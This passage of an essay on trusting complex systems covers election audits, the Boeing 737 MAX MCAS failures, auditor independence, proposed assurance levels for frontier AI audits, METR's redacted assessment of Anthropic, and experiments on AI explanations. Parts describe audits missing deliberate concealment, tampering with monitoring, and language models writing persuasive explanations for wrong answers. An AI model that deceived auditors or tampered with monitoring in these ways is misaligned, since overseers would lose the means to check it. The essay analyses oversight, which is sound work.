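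This standard is stricter than software independence, which requires that errors be detectable but not that ordinary citizens be able to detect them. A good reason to be strict about elections is that the experts who approve the machines usually work for the state or a manufacturer, and the state's current leaders may want to stay in power. If every citizen can follow the check, the losing side does not have to trust the winners' experts.

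It is doubtful whether a risk-limiting audit meets the German standard. Citizens can watch the dice and the ballots, and keep the score on a phone. But they have to accept that a score of 20 is high enough, and that 608 ballots can settle an election in which millions voted. The fair-game argument is short, but many people would have to trust a statistician that it is correct. Usually a computer program also turns the dice rolls into a list of ballots, and few citizens could write their own version to check it.

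Citizens depend on others even when ballots are counted by hand, because nobody can watch the count at every polling station. But they depend on those people only to be honest and pay attention, which takes no special knowledge. The court did not have to consider audits of paper ballots, and might think that the essential steps are drawing the sample and reading each ballot. It seems more likely that working out who won from the sample is also essential, in which case an audit would not be enough by itself. Officials could add full hand counts in a few districts that citizens choose. These would be easy to follow, but would not give the same protection against a wrong national result.

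### What such a design needs

Both designs need a precise statement of what counts as correct. For the Riemann hypothesis, the statement is a few lines of Lean, and for an election it is that the declared winner has the most votes on the paper ballots. Checking the result must also take less work than producing it. Con-leche took minutes to check a proof that mathematicians had sought for more than 160 years, and auditing a few hundred ballots takes much less work than a full count.

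Some people still have to understand the formal statement, the checker or the statistics. But these are much smaller than the system that produces the results, and they can stay the same when that system changes, such as when an AI model is replaced or the voting machines get a software update. This avoids the problem of diagnostic systems whose records go out of date with each update.

A diagnostic system's answers are usually hard to check. It may be clear what would make a diagnosis correct, but finding out whether it is correct might require an operation or months of waiting. If doctors had a quick and certain test for the disease, they would probably use it instead of the system. A crash reveals a self-driving car's mistake too late. For a parole decision, people may not even agree on what a correct result would be.

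Sometimes one part of a problem can still be checked. In a hospital pump, a simple separate device could measure the flow and shut the valve if it exceeds the prescribed rate, whatever the pump's software does. The device could not check whether the doctor had prescribed the right dose.

Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages*, apply a similar approach to rules for finding harmful genetic variants. Before a rule is used, their software checks that it relies on a permitted kind of evidence. For example, it would reject a rule that presented evidence about a whole gene as evidence about one variant in that gene. They suggest that formalising and validating a system's rules, and not only explaining them, can lead people to trust it. But a rule could pass all these checks and still pick out the wrong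 variants.

A written definition of correct behaviour can also be wrong, as with the Airbus at Warsaw, whose software met its requirement exactly. Nobody has a complete definition of a correct answer for much of what a general-purpose AI model does, such as giving advice or summarising a long report. People who rely on its answers then need evidence about the model itself, or about the people who vouch for it.

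## Who must understand the system, and what makes their word good?

A person who vouches for a system must know enough to tell whether it is sound. People who only use it can know less, but what they need to know depends on the decision they face. The table shows this for a new program that helps to control an airliner.

| Party | Decision | Knowledge it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (the manufacturer) | How to design the program, and when it is ready | How it works, how it affects the rest of the aircraft, and what a crew will do if it fails |
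| Independent checker | Whether the evidence supports the manufacturer's claims | Enough about the internals to know where to look and which tests to repeat |
| Regulator | Whether the aircraft may carry passengers | Strong overview knowledge, and enough understanding to notice what the manufacturer has left out |
| Operator (the airline) | Whether to buy it, and how to train crews and maintain it | Its limits and known failures, and what it assumes about training and repairs |
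| User (the pilot) | What to do in the next few seconds | What the program does, how to recognise a failure and how to stop it |
| Affected person (the passenger) | Whether to board, and whom to hold responsible | Who approved the aircraft, how independent they are, and how such aircraft have performed |

The manufacturer needs the deepest understanding, although no single engineer has to have all of it. Passengers, like Goldman's novice, can only judge the experts. Pilots don't need to know the code, but they do need to know that the program exists, and most Boeing 737 MAX pilots were unaware of it.

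### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them further forward. When the nose was already pointing steeply upwards, the engine housings added lift, which made it too easy to pull the nose up further. An aircraft stalls if the angle between its wings and the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, becomes too large. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). When a sensor showed a large angle of attack, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

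Boeing originally designed MCAS only for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could tilt the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after test flights had shown a similar problem at low speed, Boeing dropped the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time, so a single faulty sensor could now activate it in ordinary flight. Pilots could interrupt it with switches on the control wheel, but it started again five seconds later if the sensor reading was still high.

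Boeing had a commercial reason to say little about this. It had told airlines that pilots of earlier 737s would not need simulator training for the MAX, and had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if that training proved necessary. In March 2016 a Boeing technical pilot asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA group responsible for training agreed because it believed MCAS activated only in rare high-speed manoeuvres.

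American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, who then act for the agency while the manufacturer pays their salaries. The FAA delegated much of the work on the MAX, eventually including the safety assessment that covered MCAS. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the report of a US House committee that investigated the arrangement, cites a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees. Of those who replied, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

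The *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Boeing had spread the information over several documents and had not presented MCAS for evaluation as one complete function. The reviewers thought that if FAA engineers had known the details, they would probably have looked harder at this new use of the stabiliser and might have noticed that it could overpower the pilots' controls.

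Boeing also misjudged the pilots. It assumed that a crew would respond to an unwanted activation within about four seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this in a simulator without the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic". The House committee found that Boeing had not told the FAA about this session.

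On 28 October 2018, a badly calibrated sensor on a Lion Air MAX in Indonesia read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the crew cut power to the stabiliser's motor and finished the flight by hand. Their note to the maintenance engineers did not mention this. On the aircraft's next flight, the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times and then handed control to the first officer, who countered it less strongly. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

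Boeing and the FAA then told pilots to cut the power to the motor if this happened. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody corrected the flaw, but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019, a faulty reading set off MCAS soon after an Ethiopian Airlines MAX took off. The crew cut the power, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser with the hand wheel. They turned the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died, bringing the total to 346.

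### Ignorance, misunderstanding and deception

The pilots lacked an overview of the system. They could have learned from one page in the manual that MCAS existed, that one bad sensor could activate it and that it would keep reactivating. Lion Air's maintenance engineers lacked similar knowledge about their own aircraft because the note was incomplete. The Ethiopian crew knew which switches to use, but this did not save them. Knowing how a system fails is not enough if the remedy doesn't work in the conditions the failure creates.

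Boeing and the FAA did not understand the system well enough. Boeing's engineers knew the parts but did not work out how a stronger MCAS, a single bad sensor and several simultaneous alarms would together affect a crew, and the FAA did not know enough to ask about this.

Other failures involved dishonesty. Boeing discovered in 2017 that an alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most of the aircraft, but told neither the FAA nor the airlines until after the first crash. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, it admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the extension of MCAS to low speeds. Prosecutors charged only one of the two, and a jury later acquitted him. According to the account Boeing accepted, the pilots learned of the extension in November 2016, months after the request to leave MCAS out of the manual. The FAA therefore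 seems to have been misinformed at first because of poor communication inside Boeing, and then deceived when people who knew the truth did not correct the mistake.

The redesigned MCAS compares the readings from both angle-of-attack sensors, activates only once each time they show a high angle, and cannot overpower the pilots. The FAA also requires pilots to have simulator training that covers MCAS.

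### Who pays the checker?

Delegation is attractive because the people who know an aircraft best usually work for its manufacturer. The international reviewers did not object to the amount of delegation, provided the regulator stays closely involved. Outside checkers are more independent than employees but usually know less, and they may still depend on the manufacturer for money.

An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that this dependence can make auditors much less truthful. Factories there had to hire and pay their own pollution auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan report that these auditors found 7% of factories above the legal limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. For about half of the 473 factories in the study, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee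 from a central fund, and had others recheck some of their readings. Auditors working under this system were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories responded by polluting less. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment alone.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, draw similar lessons for companies that develop the most capable AI models. They cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to stop enormous frauds, as warnings about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. An auditor whose fee stays the same whatever the result may still hope for more work, so a fixed fee is not enough. Some other fields consider a firm's independence threatened when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its annual fees. Brundage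 and colleagues think such a limit might have to be higher for AI, where there are few clients. They also want lead auditors to own no shares in the companies they audit, and urge research into ways to pay auditors without making them depend on those companies.

Auditors also need a reason to be careful. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body, with government-approved standards, that could inspect audits and revoke an auditor's accreditation. They cite evidence from finance that audits improve when lead auditors have to sign their findings. They would also give auditors who work in good faith some legal protection. The balance is difficult because auditors who risk nothing may be careless, but those who could be ruined by an honest mistake may refuse the work or write reports too vague to be wrong.

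Finding skilled auditors is a separate problem, because few people understand frontier AI and many of them own shares in the companies that build it. A strict rule against conflicts of interest might therefore exclude the most competent auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest using recent employees for narrow technical tasks under an independent lead auditor. This seems a sensible compromise if the lead auditor can follow their work.

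### What an auditor of AI can see

An honest and skilled auditor can still learn little without access. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators of frontier AI had only black-box access, and often saw no more than ordinary users did. Most assessments were one-off. Companies often did not disclose how evaluators had tested a model, and sometimes did not name the evaluators.

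Deeper access includes inspecting the model itself, but the *AuditBench* experiments suggest that this does not always help much. An auditor may learn more from training records, reports of past incidents and interviews with staff. For instance, an auditor who had seen the record of Boeing's 2012 simulator session would have had good reason to question the four-second assumption without reading any of MCAS's code.

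Brundage and colleagues are particularly worried about what they call abstraction errors, in which a sound finding about one part leads to a false conclusion about the whole. An auditor might examine a company's best-known model and miss a riskier one that only its staff use. The company might change the system after the audit, for example by giving the model a new tool or relaxing a filter. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat might still do harm as part of a larger system that chains many steps. A company might also protect its public product well but leave the model's weights easy to steal, and a thief could then run the model without the safeguards the auditor had approved.

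Boeing's simulator tests led to a similar error. They may have correctly shown how crews responded when the nose moved down, but a real sensor failure also set off other alarms.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make clear how much an audit can support. In the table, grey-box access means seeing some but not all of a system's internals. The costs are their own very rough estimates.

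| Level | Length | What auditors can see | What they could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system from outside, a few internal documents, some key staff | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access to the main systems, samples of training and test records, staff from several departments | Problems in anything they did not sample, long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
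| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, and any process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus computing hardware, tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

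At AAL-1 the auditors mostly take the company's word. They might conclude that in three weeks they found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2 they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, and might repeat some of the company's tests, but they still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. At AAL-3 they drop most of that assumption. AAL-4 is meant to convince even a hostile party, such as a foreign government checking that a rival is keeping to an agreement.

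Brundage and colleagues recommend at least AAL-1 for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 soon for the companies closest to the state of the art. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 would be very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They also want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when the system changes significantly, which would help with outdated records.

The levels describe how thoroughly auditors investigate, but nobody has measured how often an audit at each level would find a serious flaw or a lie, so we don't know how much more confidence an AAL-2 audit should give than an AAL-1 audit. Several of the people behind the proposal also work for organizations that assess AI companies, and might gain from more auditing. This is a reason to look for evidence that the levels work, though it is hard to see who else would know enough to design them.

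### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recently had unusually deep access to Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on this for eleven weeks. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data, such as test scores, computing and staff numbers. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

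METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration.

The public cannot see most of the reasons for METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could remove any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say which findings depended on the redacted evidence.

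A reader may reasonably conclude that well-informed outsiders thought the rate had roughly doubled. In Hardwig's terms, the reader has good reason to think that METR has good reasons. How strong that reason is depends on METR, whose record is encouraging. In May, METR (2026) had publicly found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, which suggests METR is willing to criticise a company whose cooperation it needs.

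METR also noticed an omission that the public could not have detected. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report described the acceleration as "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public statement matched the central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two. METR's evaluators agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

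A reader who accepts only the published evidence should be less sure that the rate has doubled. An analysis of test scores puts the acceleration at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other versions of the analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that the unpublished evidence makes a stronger case. It may well do so, but evidence can be more informative without giving more support to the same conclusion. METR writes that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another team might have read it differently, and readers cannot check whether it would have.

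Readers also cannot rule out that Anthropic withheld something from METR. Brundage and colleagues count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first AAL-1 audits, and METR said at the time that its methods would not have held up if the developer had tried to game the review. The 2026 assessment was longer and had better access, which made it more like AAL-2. But it covered a narrower question than a full audit, and it was probably not designed to catch deliberate deception either.

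A British parliamentary committee has asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December 2026, but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), in a letter with the same title, asked the same day for a copy in confidence by 11 December.

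Byrne seems right that a good reason not to publish something isn't always a good reason to keep it from everybody. But politicians may be no better than other laypeople at judging the evidence. A second team of evaluators, bound to secrecy but free to disagree with METR in public, would probably give readers more assurance than politicians could.

Any such arrangement depends on the company's consent. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing. Even an evaluator who takes no money from the company can lose access, and so may hesitate to offend it.

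### Can audit become a ritual?

The accounting scholar Michael Power doubts that more auditing necessarily makes anyone safer. In *The Audit Society* (1997), he described how audit had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, schools, universities and environmental protection. Auditors could seldom judge this work directly, so they checked whether each organization had a system for controlling its own work. Power called this the "control of control". Organizations then made themselves easier to audit by writing more procedures and recording more of what they did.

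Power thought audits could go wrong in two ways. An organization may keep the audit separate from its real work, so that one department produces documents while everybody else carries on as before. The Nimrod safety case is a good example, since very few people at the aircraft's home base knew about it. Or the audit may take over the work, so that staff do what auditors can count instead of what matters. Either way, the audit reassures people, and because nobody has said clearly what it should achieve, they respond to a failed audit by demanding more audits.

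One reply is that Power generalises too much. *In Search of the Audit Society* (2000), by Mary Bowerman, Helen Raby and Christopher Humphrey, questions how well his description fits British health care, police and schools, where checking takes many different forms. Another reply is that removing a bad audit may leave people with only the maker's word.

The Gujarat experiment supports both Power and his critics. The original pollution audits were close to pure ritual, since factories paid for them, auditors filed them, and the results were mostly false. But the improved audits reduced the factories' pollution. In both cases the auditors were supposed to measure what came out of the chimney, not assess the factory's procedures for controlling it, so others could check whether they had done their job.

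Brundage and colleagues warn against audits that become a "checkbox exercise". They want auditors to choose their own tests, follow up anything suspicious and try to break the system. But their answer to abstraction errors is to audit the whole company, including its governance and safety culture, where auditors are most likely to end up just checking documents. It is much easier to confirm that a company has a procedure for stopping a dangerous release than to confirm that anyone would use it when a competitor is about to release first.

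The Gujarat researchers could detect false reports because they sent others to repeat the readings. An oversight body for AI auditors could similarly plant known flaws in test models and false statements in test documents, then count how many the auditors find. This would also begin to show how much more the higher assurance levels are worth.

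## Do explanations help people judge when to rely on a system?

Even a system that has passed a careful audit will sometimes be wrong, so its users have to decide whether to accept each output. Many researchers have hoped that explanations would help. For example, doctors who see the reasons for a system's diagnoses might accept the diagnoses with good reasons and reject the others. In experiments, explanations have often made people trust a system more or accept more of its advice, but they have rarely made people much better at telling right advice from wrong.

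### More trust or better-placed reliance?

People rely on a system well if they accept its correct outputs and reject its wrong ones. Researchers call accepting a wrong output overreliance and rejecting a correct one underreliance. The invented figures below are for a system that gives advice in 100 cases and is right in 80.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (out of 80) | 60 | 66 |
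| Wrong advice accepted (out of 20) | 5 | 14 |
| All advice accepted | 65 | 80 |
| Well-placed decisions | 75 | 72 |

With explanations, people accept more of the advice and would probably report more trust in the system if surveyed. But they catch only six of its 20 mistakes instead of 15, and they make fewer good decisions overall.

The number of good decisions can be misleading too. If explanations persuaded people to accept all of the system's output, 80 of their decisions would be good, more than in either column, even though they would catch none of its mistakes. When a system is more accurate than its users, almost anything that leads them to accept its output more often will also improve their accuracy.

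*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found that in much of the earlier research, the AI alone was more accurate than people working with it. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with an AI that explained its advice. The AI alone was right 87% of the time, so people would have done better by always agreeing with it. A fair test of whether explanations help people judge when to rely on an AI has to count separately how often they follow its right advice and how often they follow its wrong advice.

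### Readable models and large mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people notice a model's mistakes more easily when they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 laypeople estimated apartment prices with help from a simple model. Some of the 1,250 participants in the first experiment could see the model's workings, including the $350,000 it added for each bathroom, while others saw only its estimates. The model used either two facts about each apartment or eight.

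People who saw how the two-fact model worked were the best at predicting its estimates, so they understood it better. But they followed their model no more closely than people who saw only the eight-fact model's estimates followed theirs, although following it more closely would usually have made them more accurate.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model's estimate was much too high. Participants who could see the model's workings corrected this estimate less than those who could not. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result.

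The researchers suspected that the extra detail had distracted people from the odd number of bathrooms. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before they learned about the model, and those who then saw its workings corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual. The note contained nothing about how the model worked, but it essentially removed the disadvantage of seeing the workings.

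### Advice from an equally accurate AI

Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help when people and an AI are about equally accurate, so that each can correct the other. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the test questions right, which was close to how people did alone.

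Some participants saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation, usually highlighted words for a review or a short argument for a test question. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% with an explanation as well. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks, even when they were written by people.

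The overall figures combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and test questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved people's accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes about books were obvious to most people, who may therefore have learned to rely on it less.

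A more recent experiment found a small overall benefit. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations increased the share of well-placed decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the paper cautions that this gain does not show that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong, because the effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not measurably differ between the two.

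### When an explanation makes checking easier

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues think many earlier explanations failed to reduce overreliance because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. Someone who has to guess the calories in a photograph of a meal gains little from an AI's estimate for each ingredient, because judging those estimates is just as hard. On this account, people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, and often decide that checking isn't worth it. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance if it makes checking much easier.

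They tested this in five maze studies with 731 participants. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested the right one 80% of the time. In the first study, half of the 340 participants saw only the suggested exit. The others also saw a highlighted path to it, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

The path made no notable difference to overreliance in small and medium-sized mazes. But in the largest, at 50 squares by 50, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Solving a maze that size takes a long time, while checking whether a line crosses a wall is fairly quick.

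The later studies supported the same account. Explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to use. A highlighted path, for instance, takes less effort to check than a list of directions such as "left, up, right". People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they could earn more money for correct answers. This suggests that overreliance is partly a choice and that people will make more effort if they have a reason to.

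However, a path through a maze is an unusually good explanation because it also proves the answer. If the path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the answer must be right, just as multiplying two proposed factors of a number shows whether they are correct. Highlighted words in a beer review may show what affected the AI's answer, but they don't prove it right, so the user still has to read the review to find out whether the writer liked the beer. The researchers also made sure that every wrong answer in the maze studies came with a visible fault. Real systems can give a plausible explanation for a wrong answer, and that explanation may not describe how they reached it.

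### Convincing explanations for wrong answers

Suppose a system is right 80% of the time and gives a convincing explanation for 90% of its right answers. If it also gives one for 90% of its wrong answers, an answer with a convincing explanation still has an 80% chance of being right. If it gives one for only 30% of its wrong answers, that chance rises to about 92%, and the chance for an answer without a convincing explanation falls to about 36%. Explanations can therefore help people judge answers only if wrong answers tend to have less convincing explanations.

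Language models can write fluent arguments for wrong answers, so this difference may disappear. In *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), 205 people rated their trust in a series of AI answers with explanations, some of which were written to persuade them of wrong answers. In about 65% of the ratings, people said they had mainly gone by the explanation. In these cases, their average trust was nearly the same for wrong answers (4.53 out of 7) as for right ones (4.59).

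People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they said they had relied on what they already knew. Their trust then averaged 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. But they presumably relied on their own knowledge mostly for subjects they knew about. On the hardest questions, where users are likely to want an AI's help, people trusted the wrong answers slightly more than the right ones.

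The study had no group that saw answers without explanations, so it does not show how much of the misplaced trust the explanations caused. Still, it shows that a persuasive explanation is poor evidence that an answer is right when someone could write an equally persuasive one for a wrong answer.

### Experts who trusted the AI more than themselves

Most of these participants were laypeople, and professionals might be harder to mislead. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) studied eight professionals who look for arousals in overnight recordings of patients' brain activity, breathing and other signals. Arousals are brief disruptions of sleep that help doctors diagnose disorders such as sleep apnoea. The professionals looked for them without AI, with an AI that only marked likely arousals, and with an AI that also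 showed its confidence and which signals had influenced it.

On average, the participants rated their trust in the unexplained AI at 7.3 out of 10, in their own scoring at 8.4 and in the explained AI at 8.8. Whether they were right to trust the explained AI so much depends on who decides what counts as an arousal, because experts often disagree. The researchers used two standards: clinical scoring of the kind the AI had learned from, and a consensus of the eight participants and the original clinical scorer. They measured performance with a score from 0 to 1 that rises when real arousals are found and falls with false marks.

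By the clinical standard, the experts averaged 0.42 alone and 0.56 when they used the AI to review their work. The AI alone scored 0.70. By the consensus standard, the experts averaged 0.57 with or without the AI. The AI helped them find 84% of the arousals instead of 69%, but they also accepted many false marks. Kraft and colleagues conclude that, by this standard, the experts could not reliably tell the AI's correct marks from its false ones. This result combines the versions of the AI with and without explanations, so it doesn't show that explanations failed to help.

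When the experts reviewed their own scoring with the AI, they scored better against the clinical standard with explanations, reaching 90% of the AI's own score compared with 69% without. But each version was used with a different recording, and the AI itself did better on the one without explanations. The experts' actual scores were closer together, at 0.59 with explanations and 0.52 without. Because the AI had learned from the clinical standard, experts could also improve their scores just by agreeing with the AI more. The review also took longer with explanations, at a median of 66 minutes instead of 38.

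One expert said that the AI had marked 95% of the arousals correctly, and in one session looked only at the places it had marked. On the two recordings for which there was a consensus, only 35% of the AI's marks matched the consensus, and 62% matched the clinical standard. With the AI's help, this expert had the lowest consensus score of the eight experts. The expert may have overestimated the AI because it missed very few arousals and the expert was not counting its false marks.

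### Why explanations can mislead

One possible reason is that people interpret explanations as "a general signal of competence" instead of judging the content of each one. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a position paper, quotes this conclusion from an earlier study. It would explain why Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people accept wrong advice as well as right advice. The habit is fairly sensible with human experts, since someone who can give detailed reasons often knows more than someone who cannot, but it works badly with a system that can produce reasons for anything.

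Another possible reason, compatible with the first, is that checking an explanation takes effort, and people who don't check it can still be impressed by it. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an experiment that forced people to think harder, for example by making them wait before they saw the AI's explanation. Participants accepted wrong advice less often, but they also accepted right advice less often. They performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, so asking users which explanations they prefer may be a poor way to choose explanations.

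Prior knowledge also matters. Fan and colleagues found that people who relied on their own knowledge were better at distinguishing right from wrong answers. But Kraft and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which explanations helped less experienced clinicians most and gave experienced ones no significant benefit. Experienced clinicians can often judge a diagnosis without an explanation, so it adds little. Beginners may learn more from a good explanation, but are presumably also less able to recognise a bad one.

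### Accuracy, uncertainty and known failures

Explanations might help a user less than simpler overview knowledge of how often a system is right, when it is uncertain and where it usually fails.

Suppose a doctor and a system examine equal numbers of clear and blurred images. The system is correct on 95% of the clear images and 60% of the blurred ones, while the doctor is correct on 85% and 75%. Overall, the system alone would be correct on 77.5% of the images and the doctor alone on 80%. If the doctor follows the system on clear images and ignores it on blurred ones, the doctor will be correct on 85%. To do this, the doctor needs to know the system's record on each kind of image, but not how it works.

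*Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 196 people compared two models for recognising handwritten numbers. One was right 99% of the time in one test but only 80% in another, which suggested that it had memorised some of its examples. The other was right 95% and 90% of the time. After a short introduction to these figures, people trusted the second model more, as they should have. Some participants later also saw a picture of where a model was uncertain. They were no more satisfied with this explanation than others were with the figures alone, and did not trust it significantly more.

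Seeing the AI's stated confidence also helped people in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues. Those who saw it were more accurate than either they or the AI would have been alone. But the researchers first had to correct the confidence scores for the reviews, because those scores did not match how often the AI was right. Showing people the scores would make matters worse if the AI were 99% confident in its mistakes.

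There is little evidence that warning people about a system's known failures helps them judge when to rely on it. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in Britain to judge an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. They tried five introductions to the system, one of which warned that slightly rotating or blurring an image could greatly change the result. Only this warning reliably affected how closely people's ratings of individual cases matched the AI's performance. The match depended much more on which cases people saw than on the introduction, and it did not improve with experience. The study did not measure whether people accepted or rejected the AI's advice.

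The note about unusual apartments is better evidence because it changed people's estimates. It came when they needed it, unlike a general warning at the start. Such a note is possible only if a person or another program can recognise cases where the system is likely to fail.

### What the experiments leave open

Many studies of explanations measure only what people say about their trust. Sunny (2025), in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, reports that average trust rose from 2.98 out of 5 without explanations to 4.22 with interactive ones. The study had only 15 participants, divided among four kinds of explanation, and its results do not show whether they relied on the AI more wisely. What people say also may not match what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), how much people said they relied on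 an AI accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed its advice.

Realistic studies are rare. Kraft and colleagues cite estimates that only about a fifth of evaluations of explanations involve users, and about 5% involve real users doing their real work. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) began their final selection with 274 healthcare papers, excluded 84 because they had no evaluation with users, and kept the 82 that met all their criteria.

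The systems in the best-known experiments are also old or artificial. The apartment model was a simple formula, the maze AI was simulated, and the AI that judged reviews was far weaker than the language models of 2026. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such tasks, so users would get less practice at noticing them. These models may also write better explanations for both right and wrong answers. It is hard to say which effect would matter more, or what would happen after people had used a system for months and seen the consequences of its mistakes.

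The results are also weak evidence about how useful explanations are to auditors and developers. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues note that a data scientist looking for faults in a model may need something different from a manager using it to make a decision. Participants in the review experiments spent about 17 seconds on each review, while an auditor can spend weeks on one model. In that time, the auditor can compare explanations across thousands of cases and test them by changing the inputs, as the researchers did when they swapped the markers on chest X-rays. Explanations could therefore help an auditor find a flaw that affects every patient, even if they do not help doctors with individual cases.

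## What is owed to a person about whom a system decides?

The people in these experiments could accept or reject a system's advice. Someone whom a system turns down for a loan, a benefit or parole usually can't reject the decision. If the system is wrong about her, she has to convince someone else that it is, and the evidence that it is generally reliable will count against her.

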